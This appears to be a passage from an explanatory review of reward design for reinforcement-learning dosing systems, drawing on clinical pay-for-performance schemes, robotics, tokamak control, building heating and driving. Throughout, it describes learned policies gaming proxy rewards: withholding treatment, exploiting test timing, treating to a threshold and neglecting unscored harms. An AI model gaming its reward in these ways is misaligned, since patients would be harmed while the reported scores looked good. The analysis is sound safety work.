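These associations are good reasons to care about glucose, but they come from patients receiving ordinary treatment. A policy trained for hundreds of simulated years might reach the same score by unusual means. The closest real-world evidence comes from automated insulin pumps. In a six-month trial of 168 people, Brown and colleagues (2019) found that such a pump raised time in range from 61% to 71%, while time in range stayed near 59% in the comparison group. Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia, but one person using the automated pump developed ketoacidosis after insulin delivery failed. The trial is reassuring about this kind of control, but it was far too small and short to measure effects on survival or eyesight. The pump also used a conventional control algorithm, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

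No published study seems to have strongly optimised a policy for a glucose risk score and then measured its effect on outcomes other than glucose. The simulator can't be used to measure those outcomes because it models little besides meals, insulin and glucose. For now, the claim that it is safe to optimise strongly for a glucose range rests on trials of weaker optimisation.

### Does a ceiling make a reward safer?

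A target-range reward has a ceiling, so once glucose is at 120 mg/dL there is nothing to gain by pushing it further. This removes one serious danger, because many famous cases of reward hacking involve a score that can rise without limit. Target-range rewards are therefore arguably less dangerous than most.

But the ceiling applies to each reading, while the policy maximises the return. With a reward of 1 in range and 0 outside it, the expected return is

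P(in range at step 1) + γ × P(in range at step 2) + γ² × P(in range at step 3) + …

Raising the chance of being in range from 95% to 99% adds as much expected reward as raising it from 50% to 54%, so the policy can always gain from more effort, however well the patient is doing. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes this point with a machine told to produce exactly one million paperclips. The probability the machine assigns to having succeeded never reaches 100%, so it can always increase its expected reward by counting them again.

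This could happen in medicine without superintelligence. Suppose a system in intensive care controls both an insulin drip and a glucose drip. It might find that large amounts of both keep glucose steadier than small amounts. But large insulin doses also lower potassium, which can disturb the heart's rhythm, and a reward based on glucose alone would not account for this risk.

How much this matters depends on what the system can do. An insulin pump with a maximum dose has few unusual ways to gain the last few percentage points, so most of the gain would probably come from better control. The large trial by Gunst and colleagues found no increase in deaths when an algorithm kept intensive-care patients in a narrow glucose range.

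The proxy in the cost experiment also had a ceiling, because a bill can't fall below zero, and giving no treatment is the cheapest way to reach that limit. The policy still did terrible damage on the way there. A ceiling therefore protects patients only if every way of reaching it is acceptable. Being in range is a much better outcome than paying nothing, but the glucose reward still doesn't distinguish between the ways of getting there.

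### Why no shape of reward is immune

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), by Joar Skalse, Nikolaus Howe, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and David Krueger, defines a proxy as *unhackable* if moving from one policy to another never raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. The paper proves that if the system may use any policy, including ones that choose at random, almost no proxy qualifies, because it must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same score.

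This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of its occupancy measure, with the rewards as weights. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of occupancy measures along which the return increases. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ even slightly, some small change in the occupancy measure raises one return and lowers the other. The argument makes no assumption about the reward's shape, so it also applies to rewards with a ceiling.

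This standard is so strict that a proxy fails it even if the only reversal is between two policies that differ by a trivial amount. Laidlaw and colleagues use a more practical test, in which a proxy fails if the policy that maximises it is worse than the base policy. A time-in-range reward fails the strict test but could still pass the practical one.

The theorem also suggests a way to avoid hacking, which is to choose among a fixed, finite set of policies, where useful unhackable proxies do exist. Suppose a hospital is choosing between three insulin protocols, and trials have shown that ranking them from most to least time in range gives the same order as ranking them from fewest to most deaths. The hospital can then safely use time in range to choose among those three, but this may no longer be safe once an algorithm can create a fourth.

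### Asking for less than the maximum

A designer who can't make the reward immune to gaming can weaken the optimisation instead. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for accepting an option that is good enough. Diabetes care already does something similar. The usual goals for most adults are more than 70% of the time in range and less than 4% below 70 mg/dL, and a clinician whose patient meets both may well leave the doses alone.

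The effect of a cap on a learned policy depends on whether it applies to the long-run average or to each week. Suppose a patient spends 90% of the time in range in four weeks out of five and 60% in the fifth, for an average of 84%. If the designer caps the long-run average at 80%, the policy gets no further reward for improving the bad weeks, so it does not learn to improve them. If the designer caps each week at 80%, the average score is 76%, and the policy can raise it only by improving the bad weeks. The weekly cap seems better for the patient, but it keeps some of the incentive to make it ever more certain that each week reaches 80%.

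Stuart Armstrong pointed out another weakness of satisficing in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). Any policy that scores above the threshold is acceptable, including one that maximises the reward by harmful means. A cap removes the incentive to choose that policy but gives no reason to avoid it. The designer needs another criterion for choosing between acceptable policies, such as the lowest total dose or the closest match to normal care.

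Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) gives such a rule. A *quantilizer* starts from a trusted source of options, ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. If q is 10%, no option becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted source, so the expected harm that the proxy overlooks can rise at most tenfold. If clinicians' dosing plans cause some unmeasured injury in one patient in 10,000, the quantilizer's plans cause it in at most one in 1,000. A maximiser might choose an injurious plan every time.

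If each whole dosing plan counts as a single choice, Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem can show how small q should be. For a quantilizer, χ² is 1/q − 1. The table assumes that proxy scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward. Gains are in standard deviations.

| Top fraction q | Average proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 1 | +0.25 |
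| 30% | 1.16 | 2.3 | +0.30 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 4 | +0.25 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 9 | −0.06 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 99 | −4.1 |

As selection gets stricter, the proxy gain keeps growing, but the guaranteed worst-case true gain peaks at around 30% and then falls sharply. If the proxy and the true reward jointly followed bell curves, the true gain would be 0.8 times the proxy gain in every row, and stricter selection would always help. The gap between this gain and the worst case reflects what a designer doesn't know about extreme scores.

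Quantilizers have drawbacks in a clinic. Like a reward learned from clinicians' records, they inherit the faults of their source. Random selection also means knowingly giving some people a plan with a lower predicted score, which would be hard to explain to them. The bound on harm also weakens quickly with repetition. A pump makes 288 decisions a day, and if it picked from the top tenth each time, the bound after one day would be a factor of 10²⁸⁸, which is too large to be useful. The selection therefore has to apply to whole plans, which requires predicting how each plan would turn out for the patient.

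## What happened when clinics were paid to keep values in range

Health services and insurers have paid clinics according to how many patients have a lab value on the right side of a limit. Here the clinic acts as the policy and the payment as the reward. These schemes have run for years and covered millions of patients, so they provide evidence about strokes, transfusions and deaths that the simulators can't. The comparison is imperfect because clinic staff care about patients for reasons other than money and can do things a dosing algorithm can't, such as leaving a patient out of the count.

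### The dialysis payment that lost its lower limit

Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, also covers most people on dialysis. In *Medicare Program; End-Stage Renal Disease Quality Incentive Program* (2011), the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, set out a scheme that cut a dialysis clinic's payments by up to 2% if it missed certain standards. Two of the three measures covered patients taking erythropoiesis-stimulating agents (ESAs), the drug class that includes epoetin. One was the share of these patients whose haemoglobin averaged below 10 g/dL, and the other was the share whose haemoglobin averaged above 12 g/dL. To avoid a cut, a clinic had to match the national figures for 2008, which were 2% of patients below 10 and 26% above 12, or its own 2007 figures if those were easier.

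Those two standards pushed haemoglobin upwards. If haemoglobin follows a bell curve, 2% below 10 and 26% above 12 imply an average of about 11.5 g/dL. If a clinic lowered its average to 11, the middle of the range, with the same spread, about 9% of its patients would be above 12 and 9% below 10. Fewer patients would be near the levels that did harm in the CHOIR and TREAT trials, but the clinic would gain nothing because, as the dialysis company DaVita (2011) pointed out, the scheme had no reward for beating a standard. The clinic would also fail the standard for haemoglobin below 10 and could lose money. One commenter warned CMS that the 2% figure would lead to overuse of ESAs and proposed 10% for both limits. CMS rejected this and replied that most clinics could manage 2%.

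The lower limit lasted for one payment year. In June 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration put stronger safety warnings on ESAs, and in November CMS (2011) dropped the measure for haemoglobin below 10, citing new evidence about the drugs' safety. CMS kept the upper limit for payment year 2015.

A range with only an upper limit is a risky reward, and a change in how Medicare paid for ESAs made it riskier. Medicare had paid clinics for each dose. From 2011, as CMS (2012) describes, a single payment covered a wider set of dialysis services, including these drugs, so each dose now cost the clinic money. An algorithm given an upper limit and a dose penalty would score best by never using the drug. The measure also excluded patients who were not on ESAs, so taking a patient off the drug removed them from the clinic's score, however far their haemoglobin fell.

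Real clinics cut doses but kept treating anaemia. Chertow and colleagues (2016) found that ESA doses and haemoglobin began to fall abruptly in late 2010. Deaths and heart attacks in 2011 and 2012 were about what earlier trends predicted, and in 2012 strokes, clots in the veins and heart failure were less common than predicted. The drawback was more transfusions. The patient group Dialysis Patient Citizens (2013) cited national data in which the share of patients receiving at least one transfusion rose from 2.4% to 3.0% between September 2010 and September 2011. Transfusions can make it harder to find these patients a matching kidney for a transplant.

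The rise in transfusions came before CMS dropped the lower limit, so the missing limit does not explain it. The single payment and the safety warnings are more likely causes, though nobody can cleanly separate their effects from those of the quality scheme. The scheme's first scores used readings from 2010, but CMS did not finish the scoring rules until January 2011, too late for clinics to change those readings.

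The patient group also complained that clinics faced no penalty for haemoglobin that swung up and down, provided it stayed below 12. CMS later added a measure of transfusions, which is closer to what patients notice than a haemoglobin limit is.

### Britain's payments to general practices

The United Kingdom introduced a much broader scheme in 2004, the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF). It pays general practices according to the share of their patients who reach each target, up to a maximum share. The original targets included a blood pressure of 150/90 mmHg or less for people with hypertension, and two HbA1c targets for people with diabetes, 7.4% or less and 10% or less.

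*Effect of social deprivation on blood pressure monitoring and control in England* reports that the share of adults with an up-to-date blood pressure reading rose from 82.3% in 2005 to 88.3% in 2007. Patients' health may also have improved. Harrison and colleagues (2014) found that, by 2010–11, emergency admissions for conditions in the payment scheme were about 8% lower than expected from the trend for similar conditions outside it.

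Serumaga and colleagues (2011) followed 470,725 people with hypertension and found that the scheme had no visible effect on blood pressure control, treatment, strokes, heart attacks or deaths. Control was already improving before 2004 and continued to improve at much the same rate. Ryan and colleagues (2016) compared the UK with other rich countries and estimated about 4 fewer deaths per 100,000 people from the targeted conditions, a difference that chance could explain. Most practices were already approaching the targets, which probably left little room for a large effect.

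### Readings just below the limit

A practice can raise its score without changing anyone's blood pressure. Someone using a manual cuff judges the reading by ear and may be tempted to write down 148 when the limit is 150. Carey and colleagues (2009) found signs of this in British records, where readings just under the target became more common after the scheme began.

Automatic devices reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Association of an Automated Blood Pressure Measurement Quality Improvement Program* analysed more than 1.5 million systolic readings from 11 American clinics. With manual cuffs, 32.8% of readings ended in zero, compared with an expected 20%. With automatic cuffs, 12.4% did, close to the expected 10%. Readings of 138, just under the common limit of 140, were still more frequent than expected, particularly as the last reading of a visit.

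That pattern can arise without anyone falsifying a number. Suppose a patient's true systolic pressure is 145 and single readings vary around it with a standard deviation of 8. One reading has a 27% chance of falling below 140. If the nurse repeats a high reading up to twice and stops as soon as one falls below 140, the chance of getting such a reading rises to 60%. Repeating a high reading is good practice, because first readings tend to be too high, but stopping at the first one below 140 biases the result downward.

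The share of patients counted as in range can depend more on how blood pressure is measured than on how it is treated. *Pilot Study of Intelligent Office Blood Pressure Measurement Model in Shanghai, China* found that 90.2% of patients had controlled hypertension under conventional measurement, but only 42.0% did under an automated system, which gave systolic readings 12.3 mmHg higher on average. Payment may not have caused that gap, since the conventional figures may have included readings that patients reported themselves. Unusual clusters of readings aren't always a sign of gaming either. *Terminal Digit Preference and Threshold Avoidance in Digital Blood Pressure Measurements*, which used data from research cohorts of women in six countries, investigated an unexpected number of diastolic readings at exactly 62 mmHg, far below any threshold for treating high blood pressure.

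### Which patients count

The British scheme lets doctors exclude patients when a target is unsuitable, such as those who are terminally ill, already take the highest dose they can tolerate, or have ignored three invitations. Without these exceptions, a doctor would lose money by respecting a dying patient's wish to stop taking tablets.

But the exceptions can only raise a practice's score. In the rules for the hypertension target, the software counts every patient who met the target before it considers exclusions, so an exclusion can only remove a patient who missed it. If 70 of 100 patients meet the target and the practice excludes 10 of the others, its score rises from 70% to 78%.

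Most practices seem to have excluded patients honestly. Doran and colleagues (2008) found little evidence of widespread gaming in England, where practices excluded a median of 5.3% of patients. In the scheme's first year, though, about 1% of practices excluded more than 15%.

The scheme also has a rule for missing readings that a reward designer might copy. *Inequities in hypertension management* explains that a patient with no blood pressure reading in the past 12 months counts as uncontrolled. This gives practices a strong reason to keep testing, unlike sample-and-hold, which would keep paying for the last good result. But during the pandemic, the rule made blood pressure control appear to have collapsed. Queen Mary University of London's *Covid-19 had a significant impact on blood pressure recording* describes an analysis which found that recording had dropped sharply but control among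 those measured had changed only modestly. A designer who scores missing values as failures should therefore report the recording rate separately from the control rate among measured patients.

### Older people treated to a low HbA1c

HbA1c targets usually have no lower limit, even though low blood sugar is more dangerous to a frail 85-year-old than a slightly high HbA1c.

Many older people with diabetes have very low HbA1c values. Lipska and colleagues (2015) examined survey data on 1,288 Americans aged 65 or over with diabetes. About 62% had an HbA1c below 7%, as did 56% of those in the poorest health. Of those below 7%, 55% were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, the drugs most likely to cause low blood sugar. Tseng and colleagues (2014) studied 205,857 American veterans who took these drugs and were at particular risk of low blood sugar because of age, kidney disease or dementia. Half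 had an HbA1c below 7%, and 11% were below 6%.

Doctors were also slow to reduce treatment. Sussman and colleagues (2015) found that doctors reduced it for only 27% of older veterans with an HbA1c below 6%, compared with about 18% of those whose HbA1c was not low. A very low reading therefore made little difference. A one-sided target would produce this behaviour, because doctors get no credit for reducing treatment.

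None of these studies compared doctors paid by HbA1c with doctors paid in other ways, so they can't show how much of the overtreatment was caused by the payments. Many doctors believed in low targets anyway. Sheppard (2018), which studied British patients with mild hypertension, is somewhat reassuring. Changes to the payment scheme led to more lifestyle advice but were not associated with changes in drug prescribing.

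The British payment scheme's HbA1c target lagged behind the evidence and then caught up. In 2009, a year after the ACCORD investigators stopped their low-target treatment because of excess deaths, the scheme lowered its strictest limit to 7%. It raised the limit back to 7.5% in 2011, and since 2019 it has used a limit of about 9% for people with moderate or severe frailty.

### What a dosing algorithm could copy

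Paying for some activities can also draw attention away from unpaid ones. Doran and colleagues (2011) compared 23 paid and 19 unpaid activities in British practices. At first, paid care improved faster than its earlier trend, but by 2007 unpaid care had fallen slightly below the level its earlier trend predicted. All four mechanisms have counterparts in algorithms, though some match more closely than others.

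| Mechanism | In a clinic | In a dosing algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the measurement | Rounding down, or retesting until a reading passes | Can't round, but could exploit the timing of tests |
| Choosing the patients | Excluding or turning away difficult cases | Only if it can decline a case |
| Treating to the threshold | Adding a drug to move HbA1c from 7.6% to 7.4% | Yes, and more consistently than a doctor |
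| Neglecting what is not scored | Skipping unpaid checks | Yes, for anything missing from the reward |

The timing of tests gets too little attention. If a heparin policy adjusts the infusion every hour but is rewarded only when there is a real test, it isn't penalized for an overdose that wears off before the next sample.

Usually only an institution can raise its score by choosing its patients. An algorithm that must advise on every patient can't avoid the difficult ones, but the company selling it can choose which hospitals and patients it serves. Some systems also hand difficult cases to a clinician. If those cases are then left out of the score, the algorithm can raise its average in the same way as a practice that excludes its failures. Counting every patient who started treatment, whether the algorithm or a clinician finished it, prevents this.

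Neglect and treating to the threshold are the most worrying mechanisms, because they need no dishonesty and because an algorithm optimizes only its reward. A doctor who notices a patient growing confused, by contrast, will usually respond even without payment.

### A reward taken from a Medicare contract

In July 2026 Medicare began a ten-year test of ACCESS, another such scheme, which pays organisations to manage chronic conditions using technology. Vaidya (2026) reports in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* that four more groups of conditions, including heart failure, will join in spring 2027. There are no results yet because no patient has completed the first 12-month period.

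CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets two ways to succeed on each measure. For blood pressure, the patient must finish with a systolic pressure below 130 mmHg or at least 15 mmHg lower than at the start. For diabetes, the patient's HbA1c must finish below 7.5% or at least one point lower than at the start. Neither measure has a lower limit, so an HbA1c of 5.3% on insulin counts as a success. A frail 85-year-old with a steady HbA1c of 7.9%, which would be acceptable under many guidelines, counts as a failure unless someone intensifies the treatment.

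The second route is meant to stop organisations from avoiding people who start far from the target, which is sensible, but it also means the same final reading can earn different scores. With the starting values in CMS's *Financial Structure and Clinical Performance Webinar* (2026), a patient who finishes at 135 succeeds after starting at 152 but fails after starting at 140.

CMS withholds half of the annual payment and releases all of it if at least 50% of patients succeed. The consultancy Milliman describes the adjustment as the success rate divided by 50%, with a floor of one half. Under this formula, an organisation with 1,000 diabetes patients, for whom Medicare pays up to $336 each, gains $672 for each extra success between 250 and 500, and nothing outside that range. An organisation near the threshold does best financially by concentrating on patients who are close to succeeding.

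Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, propose using this contract to set the reward for an RL system. The policy would earn points when a patient first reaches each of three milestones, minus a cost for each action:

reward = w₁ × (first meaningful improvement) + w₂ × (first substantial improvement) + w₃ × (first sustained control) − cost

A contract's weights are prices that an insurer set to attract organisations and limit spending, not estimates of what each result is worth to a patient. This weakens the argument that a reward inherits its validity from CMS if it takes its weights from ACCESS, which treats improvement and control about equally. The argument does address a real problem, since most designers invent their weights. But CMS describes the minimum improvement as a meaningful change and not the ultimate clinical goal.

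The proposed reward also differs from the ACCESS contract it is supposed to copy. ACCESS pays for improvement *or* control, so once a patient has improved enough, reaching control brings no further payment. The proposed reward adds the milestones together. ACCESS also counts a patient only if the patient meets every required measure, while the proposed reward scores each condition separately. If 70% of patients met each of four measures independently, only 24% would meet all four. Singh and colleagues also define diabetes control as an HbA1c below 7.0%, which is stricter than the contract's 7.5%. They allow for adjustment in frail patients, but their simulation applies 7.0% to everyone.

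Their own results count against the milestone reward. They trained policies on records from simulated clinicians of varying skill and compared the milestone reward with a simpler one that scored only whether the patient's condition was controlled at the end. Some versions gave more weight to the records of clinicians whose patients did better.

| Source of the policy | Hypertension controlled | Diabetes controlled |
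|---|---|---|
| Simulated clinicians | 14% | 27% |
| Milestones, all records equal | 14% | 16% |
| Milestones, better clinicians weighted more | 12% | 17% |
| Final result, better clinicians weighted more | 18% | 42% |

For diabetes, both milestone policies did worse than the clinicians they learned from. Singh and colleagues think the milestones gave too much credit for partial responses, which weakened the incentive for full control. The simulation gave control half of the available points. The equal, ACCESS-based weights would give it a third, which would probably make the problem worse. Singh and colleagues still prefer the milestone reward, mainly because it matches the payment scheme.

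Noise probably adds to the excess credit. Under the simulated clinicians, 96% of hypertension patients reached the milestone of a 15 mmHg reduction at some point, although the average reduction was only 13.8 mmHg. Readings were weekly, and a single reading that was low by chance was enough to reach the milestone. Once a patient has passed all three milestones, the reward as printed has only negative terms, so the policy earns nothing for keeping the patient well. Singh and colleagues suggest a penalty for patients who stall or relapse, but the rewards they tested did not include one.

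ACCESS has a similar weakness. An organisation may submit its final results up to 90 days early, and a success still counts if the patient later worsens. A patient whose true blood pressure is 5 mmHg above the limit, with the same variation as before, has a 95% chance of at least one passing reading in ten. If the organisation can choose which valid reading to send, it can send a passing one.

The contract has safeguards against some of this. According to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency may randomly assign some applicants to a control group, will publish each organisation's risk-adjusted results, and can remove organisations that perform badly. Singh and colleagues also plan to send risky decisions to clinicians for review. These protections are not part of the payment formula, so a designer who copies only the weights will not reproduce them.

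## How robotics, buildings and driving use similar rewards

Outside medicine, engineers have trained learning algorithms to stay within limits in simulated robots, fusion machines, heating systems and cars. Some of their reward formulas are better than the usual clinical ones. Engineers can also let a bad reward fail and see what went wrong, which hospitals mostly can't do.

### The tolerance function in robotics

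The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing learning algorithms. Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2020), in *dm_control*, describe the software behind it, including a function named *tolerance* that turns any measurement into a reward between 0 and 1. It has four settings:

- *Bounds.* The reward is 1 anywhere between a lower and an upper limit.
- *Margin.* This is the distance outside the bounds over which the reward falls. With a margin of zero, the reward drops to 0 at the limit.
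- *Value at the margin.* This is the reward that remains at that distance.
- *Fall-off.* The designer chooses one of seven curves. Four approach zero without reaching it, and three reach it.

ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards.common*, an adaptation for another robot simulator, uses a bell-shaped (Gaussian) fall-off and a value of 0.1 at the margin unless the designer changes them. The formula outside the bounds then simplifies to

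reward = 0.1^(d²)

where d is the distance beyond the nearer limit, divided by the margin. For an aPTT range of 60 to 100 seconds and a margin of 10, a reading of 105 gives d = 0.5 and a reward of 0.1^0.25, or 0.56. The table compares this function with the logistic heparin reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| aPTT (seconds) | Tolerance function | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
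| 59 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 105 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| 110 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 180 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The tolerance function gives a reading just outside the target range a score close to 1. A patient who stays at 59 seconds scores 0.98, while one who spends a fifth of the time at 180 seconds and the rest in range scores 0.80. The tolerance function ranks these two patients correctly, and the logistic curve does not. But the tolerance function also flattens out far from the range, so readings of 120 and 180 seconds both score almost nothing.

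The same margin applies on both sides of the target range, which suits a pendulum better than blood glucose. A designer can set a different margin for each limit by multiplying two tolerance functions. With margins of 16 mg/dL below 70 and 70 mg/dL above 180, readings of 54 and 250 both score 0.1.

ManiSkill's reward code is worth plotting before reuse. With its "hyperbolic" option, the reward drops from 1 to 0.5 as soon as a value leaves the range, and is 0.05 at the margin instead of the specified 0.1. The code seems to combine the scaling for one curve with the formula for another.

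Control Suite tasks also have no state that ends an episode early, and researchers compare algorithms over a fixed 1,000 steps, so a simulated robot can't gain reward by shortening or prolonging an episode. The same formula would lose that protection in a hospital, where episodes vary in length because patients die or are discharged at different times.

Tassa and colleagues warn that learning algorithms are very good at exploiting errors in simulated physics. They ran several algorithms on every task and revised the tasks until they found no more exploits. This worked because the goal was visible. If a pendulum task rewards keeping a pole within 30 degrees of upright, anyone watching a video can see whether the pole is upright.

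### Holding a plasma in shape

A tokamak is a fusion research machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, a very hot gas. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies in a simulator and then ran them on a real tokamak in Switzerland without further adjustment. The policy set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. In the first demonstration, the plasma's edge was typically within 0.8 cm of its target position, and the goal was to be within 2 cm.

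The reward in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) converts each error, such as the distance between the plasma's edge and its target, into a score from 0 to 1. It uses the lower half of a logistic curve, stretched so that an error at or below a "good" value scores exactly 1 and an error at the "bad" value scores 0.1.

They then tested a stricter reward curve. The original settings were 0.005 for good and 0.05 for bad, presumably in metres, so any error under half a centimetre earned full reward. Policies trained with these settings held a simple shape with an average error of 0.57 cm, close to the full-reward limit. With settings of 0 and 0.025, the average error fell to 0.20 cm. This fits He and Mintz's heparin simulations, in which rewarding only the middle of the range kept patients inside it more often.

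The stricter reward gave worse results on a harder task, in which the policy had to move two crossing points in the magnetic field close together. Policies trained on the stricter reward from the start placed these points with an average error of 1.20 cm, compared with 0.67 cm for the original reward. They rarely came close enough to the target to receive any reward, so they had little to learn from. Training on the original reward first and then the stricter one reduced the error to 0.29 cm.

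Tokamak designers also have a way to stop good scores from hiding a bad one. They combine the scores x₁, x₂, … and their weights w₁, w₂, … with a function called *SmoothMax*:

total = Σ wᵢxᵢe^(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢe^(αxᵢ)

When α is well below zero, the lowest score largely determines the combined score. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), which describes similar work on an American tokamak, used α = −5. If the same function combined the seven ventilation scores of Yousuf and colleagues, the patient in shock, whose blood pressure was the only value out of range, would score 0.07 instead of 0.92.

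However, SmoothMax can lower the total when a score improves, which would matter more in a patient than in a plasma. With α = −5, this happens when the score is already more than 0.2 above the total. If the patient in shock also had a blood pH score of 0.5, the total would be 0.12, and correcting the pH completely would lower the total to 0.07. A geometric mean, which Degrave and colleagues also used, never falls when a score improves.

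When Degrave and colleagues rewarded a policy only for keeping a plasma's position and current steady, the policy also made the plasma rounder, which removed an instability that the reward did not cover. This was a good solution, and the operators could see what the policy had done. A dosing policy will also affect things that its reward does not cover, but there may be nobody measuring them.

### Comfortable rooms and cheap heating

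Heating and cooling controllers usually balance keeping the temperature within a comfort range against saving energy. For example, *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses a comfort penalty that is zero between 20 and 26 °C and grows linearly outside that range. The medical equivalent is a distance-to-range reward with a dose penalty.

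Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of the weight on comfort. They simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump and a comfort range centred on 22.5 °C, and trained policies using twelve different weights from 0.02 to 2. They also tried a weight of 100, and a strict limit that allowed no discomfort. The table gives averages over three 14-day test periods for one of their learning algorithms. Discomfort is in degree-hours, so an hour spent 2 °C outside the range counts as 2.

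| Controller | Electricity (kWh/m²) | Discomfort (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Never heating | 0 | 2,390 |
| Conventional controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| RL, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| RL, strict limit | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| RL, weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |

At the lowest weights, the best policy was to leave the heating off, even though this left the house about 7 °C outside its comfort range on average. Similarly, in the two-drug example, a high enough weight on toxicity ended treatment. Raising the weight from 2 to 100 increased electricity use by 47% but reduced discomfort by only about nine degree-hours over two weeks, or 0.03 °C on average. The equivalent in medicine would be a large increase in drug exposure for a few more minutes in range.

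The strict limit still required a weight. A test could start with the house already outside the range, so no policy could meet a limit of zero. In every run, the algorithm kept raising its own penalty for discomfort until it reached the maximum the researchers had allowed, which was 100. Heparin patients also tend to start out of range, so a designer who allows no time out of range would get a policy that depends on an arbitrary maximum in the code.

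Liebeskind and colleagues found that the weight and the type of limit affected energy use more than the choice of algorithm did. They also cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures whose designers had chosen the weights by trial and error.

Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, describe how a policy for cooling hotel rooms can exploit a bonus for using less energy than a target. It can earn the bonus by closing the cooling valve while the room gets hotter. Their comfort penalty levels off once a room is 2 °C from its target temperature, so a large enough bonus would outweigh the penalty however hot the room became. They removed the bonus and kept only the penalty for using too much energy. A dosing reward that gives a bonus for using less drug than expected would have the same flaw.

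The hotel team also had trouble with old records. The first version of its model learned from logs of the existing controller, which opens the valve when a room is hot, so hot rooms and open valves occurred together. For some rooms, the model reproduced this correlation and did not learn that opening the valve cools the room. The insulin records that Frost and colleagues studied had a similar problem. The new version has so far only made recommendations that the hotel's equipment does not carry out, so nobody knows yet whether guests would be comfortable.

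Some building rewards, such as the one in *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026), set the temperature comfort term to zero whenever the building is unoccupied. This is sensible for an office at night, but a medical reward has no equivalent period because the patient is always present.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials by Luo and colleagues in two commercial buildings, where learned controllers saved 9% and 13% of the cooling plant's energy and met the comfort limits about as often as the existing controller. The reward counted only energy, and the comfort limits were separate constraints. When no available action was safe, the system handed control back to the existing controller.

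### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on RL for self-driving cars and examined ten of them closely. They devised eight quick checks that need only the reward function and a few imagined journeys. A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning. The right-hand column adds medical examples.

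| Check | In driving | In medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Does it reward a method and not a result? | Staying in the middle of the lane | Holding the INR at exactly 2.5 |
| Does it rank courses as people would? | Prefers a crash to staying parked | Prefers a swinging aPTT to a steady near miss |
| Does it accept too much risk? | Tolerates very frequent crashes | Small penalty for severe low glucose |
| Do trained policies find a loophole? | Circling to collect rewards for progress | Not testing again after a good result |
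| Is an outcome missing? | Passenger comfort | Bleeding |
| Does it count something twice? | Collisions and the repairs they cause | Three measures of oxygen |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All eight teams that described their process | Weights chosen to make training work |
| Is the description incomplete? | Nine of ten papers | Missing limits on bonus terms |

Of the 19 publications, 13 rewarded particular ways of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These are usually good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from a pedestrian.

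Knox and colleagues compared how driving reward functions score a car that crashes halfway to its destination and one that never leaves its parking space. Of the nine reward functions described in enough detail to calculate both scores, seven scored the crash higher.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" calculates, for nine published reward functions, how often a car could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. Even the most cautious one favoured driving with a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less. The reward functions come from papers more than five years old, so the figures describe early research and not the cars on the road today.

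The same calculation works for the insulin reward of Basu and colleagues. It gives 10 points per step for glucose between 100 and 150 mg/dL, and subtracts 100 and ends the episode if glucose falls below 70. If we leave out the small dose penalty and the discounting, a patient who spends 11 steps at 120 and then drops below 70 scores +10, while a patient who stays at 160 all day, which is inside the usual range, scores 0. The reward therefore gives a higher score to dangerously low glucose, the medical equivalent of the crash, than to steady glucose in the usual range.

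The risk check shows how serious this is. Let p be the chance that an aggressive policy keeps a patient at 120 for 288 steps, which is a day if each step lasts five minutes. Otherwise the patient's glucose drops too low at once. The reward is indifferent between this gamble and a steady 160 when

0 = p × 2,880 − (1 − p) × 100

which gives p = 3.4%. The reward would accept a 96% risk of immediate low glucose for a 4% chance of a perfect day. To limit the acceptable risk to one in 1,000, the penalty would have to be about 2.9 million points. Much of the problem comes from giving no credit for 160, so it would be better to correct that first and then set the penalty.

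One objection to large penalties is that an inexperienced policy may learn to do nothing. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves. The objection is stronger in medicine because a parked car harms nobody, but a patient with a clot in the lungs needs heparin. The baseline for a dosing reward should therefore be the hospital's usual protocol, not an untreated patient.

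### Rewards for staying in balance

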